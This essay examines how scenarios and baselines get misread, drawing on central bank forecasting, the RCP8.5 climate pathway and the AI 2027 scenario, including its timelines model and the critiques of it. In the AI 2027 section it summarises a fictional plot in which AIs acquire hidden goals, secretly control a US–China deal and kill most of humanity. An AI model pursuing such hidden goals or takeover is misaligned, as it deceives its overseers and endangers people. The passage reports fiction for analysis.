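| General public | 30% | 28% | 19% | 20% |

Karger and colleagues see this as early evidence that people have begun to expect faster progress, since LEAP's survey took place at the end of the period covered by the original one, but they acknowledge that the two projects recruited different people. LEAP's earlier results suggest that recruitment matters more. Its experts had already given rapid progress an average of 22% in June 2025, so the events of the following winter aren't needed to explain a figure of about 20%. This comparison is also inexact, because it sets an average against a median and the June question was about vote shares.

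The median economist in LEAP thought rapid progress was twice as likely as the median economist in the original survey did, yet both expected unconditional growth of 2.5% a year up to 2030. The analysis of disagreement would predict this, because if rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, doubling its probability from 10% to 20% raises expected growth by only about a tenth of a point.

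At the end of 2030, researchers can compare the unconditional forecasts for that year with what happened, but they can test only one of the three sets of conditional forecasts, because the other two scenarios won't have occurred. If AI progress is moderate, for example, researchers won't learn from this survey whether the economists were right about the effects of rapid progress.

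## Baselines and alternatives in central banking and climate science

Central banks find out within a few years how wrong their forecasts were, whereas the AI panels have to wait until the end of 2030. Many central banks also publish alternative scenarios next to a baseline, so they have long experience of how audiences treat the two. The usual complaint is that audiences ignore the alternatives. Climate scientists have used shared scenarios for decades, but their most disputed one, RCP8.5, came from a set with no base case and no probabilities. Critics complain that scientists and journalists treated this extreme scenario as the expected one.

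### Bernanke's review of the Bank of England

Interest rates take time to affect prices, so central banks have to set them with future inflation in mind. Most publish a forecast for the next two or three years and use it to explain their decisions. In the 1990s the Bank of England pioneered the *fan chart*, in which shaded bands spread out from a central path to show how far off the forecast could be.

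In July 2023, after several years of large forecast errors, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's accuracy had fallen significantly, but that other central banks and British forecasters had done about as badly. None of them had foreseen the pandemic or the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine.

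He had a more basic objection to how the Bank used its central forecast. The Bank bases the forecast on the interest rates that financial markets expect, even when its own Monetary Policy Committee expects to set different ones. In an invented example, markets expect rates to fall to 3%, and the forecast shows inflation at 2.6% in two years. If the committee intends to keep rates at 4%, it may really expect inflation of 2%. A reader who treats the central forecast as a base case would then mistake a conditional forecast of 2.6% for what the committee expects.

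Bernanke therefore recommended giving the central forecast less emphasis and warning readers whenever the committee disagrees with its assumptions. He also wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios alongside the forecast. These could show what would happen if the committee chose different interest rates, if energy prices jumped, or if the committee was wrong about how the economy works. The committee would choose the most informative scenarios each time rather than repeat a fixed set.

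Climate Econometrics' *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data* lists Bernanke's twelve recommendations. The eleventh was to drop the fan charts, because they have weak conceptual foundations, add little useful information and get little attention from the public.

The Bank said on the day of publication that it would accept all twelve recommendations but phase in the main reforms, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*. Bernanke had advised it to fix its forecasting tools first. Some of its software was so out of date that staff had difficulty producing alternative scenarios.

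The Bank has since begun using scenarios, but some observers think they are too similar to the main forecast, according to *Dark corners* (Hinge, 2026), a feature in the trade publication Central Banking. Michael Saunders, a former member of the committee, defends the Bank's choice. Scenarios can either show the wide range of possible outcomes or explore a finely balanced decision, and he says the Bank has mostly done the second. For example, a scenario about pay growth of 4% can help the committee decide on interest rates now, even though it leaves out most of what could go wrong.

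Deputy governor Clare Lombardelli similarly said in May 2025 that the Bank's scenarios covered a limited number of economic mechanisms and were not a comprehensive view of the risks. They also weren't mutually exclusive, since parts of an upside and a downside scenario could happen together. Readers who treat the scenarios as the full range of possible futures are therefore misreading them.

### What other central banks publish

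*Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026) covers 25 central banks. Its publisher, the Bank for International Settlements, is owned by central banks. About 45% of the 25 banks published scenarios in 2025, up from about 25% before the pandemic. The use of fan charts had hardly declined despite Bernanke's criticism, and almost 75% of the banks still used them. Almost 70% described the main risks in words.

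Many more central banks use scenarios than publish them. Hinge cites a 2025 survey of 47 central banks in which 89.4% used scenarios at some stage of making monetary policy, but only 43.5% published alternative forecast paths when presenting their decisions.

Scenarios can show some things that fan charts can't. In 2020 nobody knew whether there would soon be a vaccine against the coronavirus. Suppose a forecaster had expected growth of 6% with a vaccine and −2% without one, and thought the two equally likely. The average is 2%, which the forecaster doesn't expect in either case. A fan chart centred on 2% would put its darkest band around an unlikely outcome, while two scenarios would show both likely ones. The width of a fan chart also usually depends on past errors, so one huge shock can make later charts so wide that they rule out little.

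Choosing the scenarios is harder. Central banks rarely present more than one or two at a time, and the BIS warns that this can draw attention to some risks and away from others that matter as much. The banks must also decide how severe to make each scenario. Readers learn more from a severe scenario than from a mild one, which adds little they couldn't guess from the baseline, but a severe scenario is also less likely and may seem too remote to matter.

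A central bank has a further problem because it can change the outcome. In an example from BIS's model, a surge in demand would raise inflation by 2 percentage points if interest rates stayed the same, but only half as much if the central bank raised them. Readers who see only the smaller rise in inflation may wonder why the bank needs to raise rates, while readers who see only the larger one may conclude that the bank would let inflation rise. BIS suggests showing both.

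Several central banks were revising their scenarios in spring 2026, after war in the Middle East added to the uncertainty. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, makes its scenarios by adding shocks to its baseline. Asa Olli Segendorf, who heads its monetary policy department, told Hinge that it was "leaning towards showing how dominant risks could materialise" rather than making small changes to the main path. Staff at the Czech central bank, who usually prepare two to four scenarios for internal use, were producing more.

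The Bank of Canada went further in April 2025, temporarily replacing its headline forecast with scenarios after the American government announced sweeping tariffs. Don Coletti, an adviser to the bank's governor, said the bank would keep its credibility by showing that it was ready for different outcomes rather than by claiming more certainty than it had.

### Schnabel's and Lane's worries

Two members of the European Central Bank's Executive Board have worried about opposite mistakes. In *The future of inflation (forecast) targeting*, Schnabel (2024) said that most people who follow the ECB focus on its point forecast for inflation two to three years ahead and neglect its scenarios. She thought this gave them a false sense of precision. In June 2022, for example, the ECB and the euro area's national central banks forecast inflation of 3.5% for 2023, but it was 5.4%.

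Schnabel suggested that the scenarios themselves might be partly to blame. Most changed only part of the economy or described extreme events, so they didn't seriously challenge the story behind the baseline. She proposed publishing realistic alternatives that did. In the baseline at the time, workers' productivity recovered and companies accepted lower profits as wages rose. In her alternative, productivity stayed low, companies passed more of their wage costs on to customers, and inflation took longer to fall. She added that there might no longer be a central scenario if several paths were equally realistic.

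The ECB's scenarios for consumer confidence, published five months later, show why a reader interested in inflation might ignore the alternatives. Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, included them in his speech *Monetary policy under uncertainty* (Lane, 2024). In the worst of the three, confidence fell and stayed low, which cut economic growth by 0.3 percentage points in 2025 and 0.6 in 2026. But none of the scenarios changed inflation by more than 0.1 points in any year.

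In the same speech, Lane warned that publishing many scenarios without enough context could displace attention from the most likely outcome to unlikely hypothetical events. But he also said that publishing too few could distract people from other risks.

Lane developed this second concern in *The communication of monetary policy decisions* (2025), where he argued against publishing a small "curated" set of alternative scenarios at every meeting. The chosen scenarios might highlight risks that turned out not to matter, and give the impression that the ECB had considered too few. The 26 members of the Governing Council would have to agree on the set each time, and ECB staff can already test policies against many more scenarios in private.

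*ECB's Lane queries value of publishing economic scenarios* (Schneider and Canepa, 2025), a Reuters article, reports that Lane thought publishing alternatives "may raise more problems than it solves". The quoted words are the reporters' summary, which is broader than what Lane said. He called scenarios about specific risks, such as the war in Ukraine, valuable, and said the ECB would publish some about American tariffs the following month. He also accepted that curated sets of scenarios could help central banks whose policymakers endorse the forecast together but vote individually.

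Schnabel and Lane agree that policymakers should look beyond the baseline, but they disagree about how much of that analysis the public should see. Schnabel worries more that the public will trust the baseline too much, while Lane worries more that a few published alternatives will mislead people.

An exercise in Lane's 2024 speech shows how much the choice of scenarios can matter, even to experts. ECB staff designed three policies, each suited to a different version of the economy, and calculated how badly each policy would do in all three versions. The table shows the loss, a measure of how far inflation and output miss their desired levels, as a percentage increase over the best case.

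| Policy designed for | Normal economy | Persistent inflation | Amplified effects of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal economy | 0% | 94% | 86% |
| Persistent inflation | 6% | 81% | 135% |
| Amplified effects of policy | 5% | 96% | 77% |

The staff used the *min-max* rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst result is least bad. If they considered only the first two policies and the first two versions of the economy, they would choose the policy for persistent inflation, because its worst loss is 81% rather than 94%. Adding the third version raises that policy's worst loss to 135%, so they would choose the policy for a normal economy instead. This happens however unlikely they think the third version is, because the rule doesn't use probabilities. Whoever selects the scenarios therefore has a great deal of influence over the decision.

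Policymakers can also prepare for an unlikely scenario while keeping their baseline. In September 2023, the ECB raised its interest rate from 3.75% to 4%, partly as insurance in case inflation stopped falling. According to Lane, the ECB was already seeing inflation fall gradually, and its baseline still had inflation returning to target.

### How audiences respond

Schnabel and Lane were speaking from experience rather than reporting measurements. The most relevant experiment tested uncertainty bands rather than scenarios. In *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, Rholes and Petersen (2020) put people in groups of seven in a simulated economy for two sets of 30 rounds. In each round, participants forecast inflation for the next two periods and said how far off they might be, earning money for accuracy.

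In the game, an automated central bank gave some groups no forecast, others a single forecast path for the next five periods, and others the same path with a shaded band around it. The table shows how many first-time players forecast the next period as a fully rational player would.

| Information from the central bank | Rational forecasts for the next period |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| A single path | 86% |
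| The same path with an uncertainty band | 57% |

The band also made people trust the central bank's forecast less. Compared with people who saw only the path, those who saw the band made larger errors when forecasting two periods ahead, disagreed more and were less certain.

This looks like strong evidence for publishing one number, but the simulated economy rewards people for believing it. Inflation in each round was

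1.54 × expected inflation next period − 0.58 × expected inflation in the period after + 0.08 × a demand shock.

The two expectations were the group's median forecasts. If everyone raised their forecast for the next period by one point and left the other unchanged, inflation would immediately rise by 1.54 points. The central bank assumed in its projection that people would forecast rationally, so the projection was more likely to come true if most of the group believed it. When participants each played alone in their own economy, neither kind of projection consistently reduced disagreement or uncertainty. Rholes and Petersen conclude that projections work mainly by coordinating people's expectations.

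Expectations affect inflation outside the experiment too, so a central bank may lose some influence if it emphasises doubt. But the automated bank had an exact model of its economy, while the ECB did not know how the war in Ukraine would affect prices. Anyone who trusted the ECB's single number in June 2022 would have underestimated 2023 inflation by almost two percentage points. The band also came with no reasons why the projection might be wrong, so the experiment can't show how people respond to an alternative with a story.

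Traders may pay more attention to uncertainty than the public does. Rholes and Petersen cite research by Rholes and Sekhposyan, which found that short-term market interest rates responded at least as strongly to changes in the width and lopsidedness of the Bank of England's forecast distribution as to changes in its centre. Some traders evidently use the information in fan charts, though Bernanke may still be right that the public ignores them.

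Traders may also try to work out why someone chose a particular scenario. When Schnabel set out alternative scenarios for inflation in another speech, an analyst at MNI pointed out that all of them implied slower interest rate cuts than the baseline. The analyst had already described her as one of the ECB board members most inclined towards high rates. The cuts that markets expected by the end of the year barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.66 percentage points. French and Dutch inflation figures came out at about the same time, so the speech may not have caused even this small change.

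There is better evidence that the public misunderstood central banks when they described in words where interest rates were likely to go. More than half of the banks in BIS's survey gave such guidance in the 2010s, but only 20% still did by 2025. According to BIS, the public often took it as an unconditional promise, even when the central bank had tied it to particular economic developments.

The Riksbank has published scenarios and forecasts of its own interest rate since 2007, and Swedish television news now discusses the scenarios. Segendorf, who works for the Riksbank, says the public has learned that the scenarios are conditional, but she cites no survey to support this. If she is right, repetition and explanation can prevent people from mistaking a scenario for a forecast.

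### Attaching probabilities to central bank scenarios

The Federal Reserve's staff have written alternative scenarios since the mid-1990s but have not given probabilities for them, even in confidential briefings. The briefings also contain separate statistical estimates of how likely different growth rates are. A policymaker can therefore read a scenario about a financial crisis and see elsewhere that the risk of recession has risen, without learning how likely that crisis is.

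Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, propose a way to connect the two, which they call *Scenario Synthesis*. It has three steps:

1. Treat the baseline and each scenario as a conditional forecast with its own range of outcomes rather than as a single line.
2. Choose a *reference distribution*, an unconditional forecast that comes from a statistical model or a survey.
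3. Find the weights that make the combined scenarios match the reference distribution as closely as possible.

An invented example has a baseline and one alternative, a credit crunch.

| Growth next year | Baseline | Credit crunch | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| 0% to 2% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Above 2% | 60% | 5% | 49% |

The credit crunch gets a probability of 20%, because weights of 80% on the baseline and 20% on the credit crunch reproduce the last column exactly. For growth below 0%, for example, 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%.

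The method can also show that a scenario is missing. Suppose the reference distribution gave a 10% chance of output falling by more than 4%, while neither the baseline nor the credit crunch gave it more than 2%. No combination of weights could produce 10%, because a weighted average can't be higher than the highest number in it. An earlier paper on the method, *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025), includes a measure of this incompleteness, which can signal that the scenarios leave out an important risk.

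Adrian and colleagues tested the method on Federal Reserve briefings from December 2007 and December 2018. The 2018 scenarios came close to covering the relevant risks and produced coherent weights. The 2007 scenarios, written shortly before the financial crisis, only partly covered the risk of low growth. One of them, a credit crunch, received meaningful weight, but the recession that followed was worse than the scenarios allowed for.

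The 2007 test also exposed the method's main weakness, since different reference distributions gave sharply different weights. The method makes the scenarios consistent with a probability forecast but can't correct errors in that forecast. In December 2007, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York saw about a 15% chance that output would shrink the following year. Professional forecasters in a survey put the chance much lower. The New York economists worked alongside colleagues who traded in financial markets and supervised the largest banks, so they could see trouble that had not yet appeared in economic statistics. In the invented example, raising the reference probability of a shrinking economy from 16% to 27% would double the credit crunch's weight to 40%.

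Similar scenarios may also be hard to tell apart. If a credit crunch and an oil shock would reduce growth by the same amount, forecasters can't tell from growth alone which deserves more weight, and would need another variable, such as inflation, to distinguish them. The reference distribution may also be least reliable when policymakers need it most. During the pandemic, the Federal Reserve's staff suspended one of their statistical risk charts because they no longer trusted its distributions.

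Anyone with the same scenarios and reference distribution could check weights like these, which could answer part of the old objection that scenario writers invent their probabilities. The New York Fed's staff already weighted their scenarios by judgement. But Adrian and colleagues tested whether the weights fit the reference distribution, not whether readers would understand them. Their work can't show whether a published weight of 20% would make people more likely to take a scenario seriously or to ignore it.

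### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Climate modellers need figures for future greenhouse gas emissions, and they can only compare their models if they all use the same ones. Around 2010, researchers created four shared scenarios, the *Representative Concentration Pathways*, or RCPs. They ranged from RCP2.6 to RCP8.5, where the number is the extra energy the climate system would be taking in by 2100, in watts per square metre. The set had no base case and no probabilities, because it was meant to cover the range of emissions in earlier research.

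RCP8.5 describes a world with about 12 billion people in 2100, slow income growth, little improvement in energy efficiency, heavy coal use and no climate policy. Riahi and colleagues (2011), who developed it, described it as a conservative business-as-usual case. The other three pathways came from models that included policies to limit emissions. RCP8.5 was therefore an obvious choice for researchers who needed a no-policy case to compare with climate action.

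In 2014, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that scenarios without additional efforts to limit emissions generally fell between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. RCP8.5 was near the top of that range, but many studies, and much of the news coverage of them, presented it as where the world was heading.

The phrase "business as usual" made it easier to turn a high-emissions scenario into a forecast without stating a probability, because people could use it for a future without climate policies, a future in which current policies continue, and the base case. Once governments have introduced some climate policies, the first two differ, and neither has to be the base case.

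Hausfather and Peters (2020) criticised this use in a comment in *Nature*. They argued that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future and was becoming less plausible every year. It required coal use to increase about fivefold by 2100, which would exceed some estimates of recoverable coal. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3 °C of warming by the end of the century, compared with nearly 5 °C in RCP8.5. They objected to presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, not to studying it.

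Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 later that year. They calculated that its total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of actual emissions, and argued that it was still the most useful of the four pathways for studying risks up to 2050. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on emissions from land use, such as clearing forests, and that fossil fuel emissions were already diverging from the pathway.

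Even if Schwalm and colleagues were right to recommend RCP8.5 for the period to 2050, that would not justify using it as a forecast for 2100, because much of its extreme warming comes in the second half of the century. There are two other good reasons to run an extreme scenario even if it is unlikely, but neither makes it business as usual. A strong change in climate is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a model. And if thawing permafrost released more carbon than models project, greenhouse gas concentrations could be higher than human emissions alone would suggest.

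In its 2021 report, the IPCC attached no probabilities to its scenarios, but noted that recent trends in energy made emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 unlikely. Van Vuuren and colleagues designed the newest scenario set for the next generation of climate models. They consider emissions that high implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, existing climate policies and recent trends. Even the new set's high-emissions scenario, in which climate policy weakens, has lower emissions than RCP8.5.

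Users treated RCP8.5, an extreme scenario, as a central forecast. This was in effect a case of displacement, although the set of scenarios contained no base case to displace. The designers declined to say which pathway was most likely, but that was not enough to prevent the mistake, and one of their own labels made it worse.

### Can labels explain the difference?

Central banks label a baseline, and their audiences focus on it. The RCPs had no labelled base case, and many people focused on the most extreme pathway. The two cases differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that a label prevents an extreme scenario from displacing the baseline.

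| | Central bank forecasts | RCPs |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Usually two to three years | To 2100 |
| Revisions | Usually every quarter | New sets years apart |
| Main users | Traders, journalists and other forecasters | Climate scientists, then journalists and policymakers |
| Who chooses what to highlight | The central bank | Each research team |
| Alternatives | Often close to the baseline | Far apart by design |
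| Publisher's power over the outcome | Sets interest rates | None directly |

The last row of the table may matter as much as the label. Traders have good reason to study a central bank's baseline even if they think it is wrong, because it helps them predict what the bank will do. The RCPs don't give readers similar help in predicting a government's climate policy. Central banks' alternative scenarios are also often too dull to draw attention away from the baseline, as the ECB's scenarios for consumer confidence were. RCP8.5 produced the largest and most newsworthy effects, so it might have attracted attention even next to a clearly labelled base case.

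RCP8.5 also had a misleading label, "business as usual". The comparison is therefore partly between a good label and a bad one, and can't show what would have happened if nobody had used the phrase.

A comparison within one central bank would be fairer. The Bank of Canada published a baseline before April 2025, then only scenarios for a time, for largely the same audience. Researchers could check whether journalists and traders began to treat one of the scenarios as the forecast. But the Bank dropped its baseline because of the tariffs, which were also changing people's expectations, so this comparison couldn't isolate the effect of removing the baseline.

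## AI 2027: a dated scenario read as a prediction

People came to read RCP8.5 as a forecast partly because it was labelled "business as usual". AI 2027 has a year in its title, and many readers thought its authors expected the events it describes to happen that year. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, and his co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander.

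### The story and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) begins in the present and moves forward a few months at a time. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a burrito but often bungle the job. By early 2026, a fictional American company called OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with AI than it could without it. In mid-2026, China's leader starts to nationalise the country's AI research. Footnotes add figures that readers can check, such as a 65% score for the mid-2025 agents on a test of basic computer tasks.

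Lifland summarised the rest in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In early 2027, OpenBrain's systems come close to automating all coding, and China steals them. The AIs then speed up their own development, and within about a year they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. They have also acquired goals of their own. An employee leaks the warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

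In one ending, the company keeps racing. Robots build factories that build more robots, the United States and China make a deal that their AIs secretly control, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which turns out to work.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the racing ending first. They tried for some time to write a good ending that would still work if the safety problem took more than a few months to solve, but Lifland said they could not make the politics realistic. They kept a second ending partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

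Even the authors thought some of the details were unlikely. Lifland recalled putting the chance that AIs would acquire the specific goals in the scenario at perhaps 10% or 20%. Many of the authors put the chance that AIs with the wrong goals would kill all humans at close to 50%. If those two judgements were independent, the chance that AIs would acquire those specific goals and kill all humans would be at most about 10%, even if AIs with the wrong goals were certain to take over.

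Choosing the likeliest event at every step would not have solved this problem. Lifland imagined a world in which something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome will never include such an event. But the chance of at least one over 30 months is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%, so a story without any is less likely than not. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few strange events.

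### Why the story takes place in 2027

Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024. The team later defined AGI as AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost any kind of intellectual work. By February 2025 his median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only his mode, the single most likely year. The team considered setting the story a year later but decided that this would take a lot of work and change none of its implications. They disclosed the difference in the first footnote on the website.

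The story followed Kokotajlo's view because he led the project and the team preferred to give one person the final say rather than write by committee. Lifland expected AGI several years later than Kokotajlo did. At the time, he thought there was only about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as in the story, but he considered 2027 plausible enough to help write the scenario.

The website also offered supporting research on five subjects: when AI would automate coding, how fast it would improve after that, how much computing power companies would have, what goals AIs would develop, and how well companies would protect their systems. Kokotajlo and Lifland later said that the connection between this research and the story varied by subject. They described it as looser than a reader could easily assume, which is that the team made the forecasts first and then wrote the story to illustrate them.

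| Supporting forecast | Its part in the story |
|---|---|
| Computing power | The team put its numbers directly into the story |
| AI goals | The team listed several hypotheses and used the one it thought most likely |
| Security | Mainly a check, though it informed decisions about the theft and cyberattacks |
| Speed of progress after coding automation | Helped to space out the milestones, otherwise mostly a check |
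| Date of coding automation | Mostly a check that 2027 was plausible |

The team was still working on the last two shortly before publication. Lifland estimated that the timelines model, which produced the date for coding automation, had received about 5% as much effort as the story. A critic claimed that the story did not meaningfully come from the supporting research. Kokotajlo disagreed, but he accepted that calling the timelines model a rough check was closer to the truth. He also said he would have rewritten the story if the model had persuaded him that 2027 was implausible.

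The AI 2027 website gave readers reason to treat the scenario as a prediction. Its summary, which Manuel copied into a forum post with permission, described the scenario as the team's "best guess", informed by trend extrapolations and expert feedback. Most people would describe a base case that way. The foreword was more cautious about dates, calling it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade.

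### The story's date and the forecasters' dates

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) gives a history of both men's forecasts. The table shows their median dates for AGI. For April 2026, it subtracts the shift of about 1.5 years reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
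|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft) | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| Delayed second-quarter update, 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

When AI 2027 was published, its scenario was a year ahead of Kokotajlo's median and four years ahead of Lifland's. Both men moved their dates later over the next nine months, then earlier again, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. Neither has had a median of 2027 since publication.

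The latest update also changed what the forecasts mean. The team had implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but then realised that some members had been assuming there would be none. All its forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, according to the AI Futures Project, so anyone who thinks governments or companies may slow AI down should expect later dates. The change makes the last row of the table hard to compare with the earlier ones.

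### What newspapers made of the revisions

AI 2027 spread much further than its authors expected. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, by the team's count, and a video about it later reached millions more. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He thought the title had contributed to readers' focus on dates.

When the team published a new timelines model around the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction. The AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors in the coverage. It said that the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the team was confident about 2027, and that the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Mirror* had compared the year the team previously thought most likely with a result from the new model that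 was closer to a median.

Comparing Kokotajlo's old most likely year for AGI with his new median makes the revision look larger than it was. Between April 2025 and early 2026, his most likely year moved back one year, from 2027 to 2028, and his median moved back two to three years, from 2028 to December 2030. Comparing 2027 with December 2030 gives a delay of three to four years.

The same four newspapers also attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo, according to the team. The new model's website showed Lifland's settings by default, and a note beside the graphs gave his name. Lifland's median for AGI was then about four years later than Kokotajlo's, so this mistake exaggerated the delay as well.

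This list is the team's own account, and the team had an interest in correcting the record. But some of the headlines contain errors that can be checked against AI 2027 itself. *Inc*'s headline was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". In the scenario, humanity dies in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. The revised forecasts were about when AI would reach certain capabilities, not when it would kill people. The *Mirror* promised its readers "exactly how long is left", but the forecast gave a range of decades.

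The team accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. A journalist comparing the old and new forecasts would have first found the old most likely year and the new medians, which are different measures. The team has since added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the foreword and made Kokotajlo's settings the default on the model's website. Kokotajlo had explained the difference between mode and median to a journalist around the time of publication, and said he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of it.

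### An infinite time horizon

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal and later took part in the dispute over LEAP's question. It covered only the timelines model, which estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI company's coding much faster and more cheaply than its best engineers.

One version of the model started from the length of coding task that AI could complete 80% of the time, which was 15 minutes, and assumed that this length would double in 4.5 months. In some simulations, each later doubling then took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for all the doublings, however many there are, is

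4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

Under the formula, AI can therefore complete tasks of any length after 45 months. The starting length doesn't appear in the formula, so AI that could only do nanosecond tasks would reach the same point at the same time. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting length in the team's published simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median was 2035, because the simulation gave this type of growth only about a 45% chance.

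Titotal also objected that the team had offered little evidence for the 10% figure and had treated it as certain, although small changes to it have a large effect. Another complaint was that a graph the team shared on social media did not represent the model's usual predictions.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They withdrew one of their arguments for accelerating growth and agreed that the graph was misleading. But they still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and called their model the best available. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model as one of the reasons.

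Lifland still argues that growth must accelerate. If AI eventually outperforms the best humans at tasks of every length, the length of task it can do becomes infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. He also thinks that people need many new skills to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones, but few to go from 100-year projects to 500-year ones. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't supply a date. When the interviewer asked why the curve should go to infinity in 2027 rather than 2053, Lifland replied that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape was one of the method's two biggest limitations. The other was that people disagree wildly about how long a task AI must be able to do before it can replace human coders.

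The team has since added two methods, one that extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers' work and one that extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates for the automation of coding, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The three results are not fully independent, though, because the team chose many of the inputs by judgement and acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

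Titotal's criticism weakens the scenario less than it weakens readers' reasons for believing it. Kokotajlo's median supplied the year 2027 before the published model existed, so a flaw in the model doesn't show that the year was a bad choice. But readers who trusted the date because they thought a sophisticated model had produced it were relying on a calculation that had little to do with it.

### Vivid detail and the look of research

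The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about imminent AGI, objected that AI 2027 offers a vivid narrative in place of probabilities. The experiments described earlier give his objection some support, since people often judge a detailed story more probable than a more general one that includes it.

Another critic thought the problem went beyond storytelling. AI 2027 has footnotes, graphs, several authors and nearly 200 pages of supporting material, which make it look like established science. The critic thought the team had included enough warnings about uncertainty, and that more would not have helped because the document's style undermined them. Lifland replied that the guesses deserved more weight than arbitrary ones because they came from people who had thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone else. He agreed that the forecasts relied on a great deal of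 guesswork and that the summaries should have made this clearer. He also accepted that the team probably should have made its uncertainty about dates clearer at the outset, or taken the time to move the story's events to later dates.

The team favors a concrete story because people can argue with its steps, which they can't do with an abstract warning. Someone who doubts that China would steal an AI system, or that a committee would vote to keep racing, can point to that step and say what would happen instead. Lifland also told AXRP that people are more likely to finish a story, and that a scenario makes the subject feel "more pressing or real". Marcus worries about that same effect, but Lifland considers it useful because he thinks most readers had been expecting AGI too late.

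The response was not quite what the team wanted. A few people wrote alternative scenarios, but Lifland found them less exciting than he had hoped. Much of the best criticism addressed the timelines model, which had taken little of the team's effort, rather than the plot. Critics paid more attention to the formula for a curve in that model than to whether AI companies would behave as OpenBrain does.

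### A most likely year that comes too early

Some readers accepted the scenario format but objected to the year. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why a team whose median forecasts were 2028 and 2031 hadn't set its story in 2029 or 2030, and said that choosing the most likely year seemed a little disingenuous. The commenter also worried that if 2027 passed uneventfully, many people would dismiss everyone who had warned about AI.

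Lifland replied that the most likely year was a fair choice as long as the authors were open about it and it was not extreme. He suggested a range from about the 15th to the 85th percentile of the forecast. He added that it would probably have been reasonable for him to argue for a date between his own median and Kokotajlo's. He also said the team had not explicitly chosen 2027 to help the story spread.

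Another commenter compared the story to a project plan. A person might expect a project to take six months but list steps that take only four, because the other two months are for delays that nobody can specify in advance. For the same reason, a step-by-step story tends to finish earlier than its author expects, even when the author isn't trying to alarm anyone. But a manager who sees only the list of steps will expect the work in four months, so the plan has to mention the time allowed for delays.

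Caution is also an argument for an early date. People need to prepare for a serious danger in 2027 even if it has less than a 50% chance of arriving by then, just as a town prepares for floods that probably won't come this year. This justifies writing the scenario, but not leaving the probability out of the title, which is all that many people see.

### Checking the story against events

AI 2027 gives dates and numbers, so the team can compare them with what happened. For each measure, the team estimates how fast reality has moved relative to the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, for example, 12 months of progress in the scenario take 16 months in reality.

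In April 2026, the team used a pace of roughly 65% of the one predicted in AI 2027, which would mean AI automates coding in 2028. In its next update, the team estimated 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. If progress continued at 75%, AI would automate coding in mid-2027. The team had also dropped some older predictions from the comparison, so part of the rise may come from the change in method.

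The AI Futures Project also graded parts of the story without a score:

- It judged the chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", to be very accurate.
- It counted the chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", as more of a miss, because China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects.
- The story put the best Chinese company about six months behind the American leader, and one analysis found a gap of about seven months.
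- OpenBrain was more secure by then than the team thinks real AI companies are.
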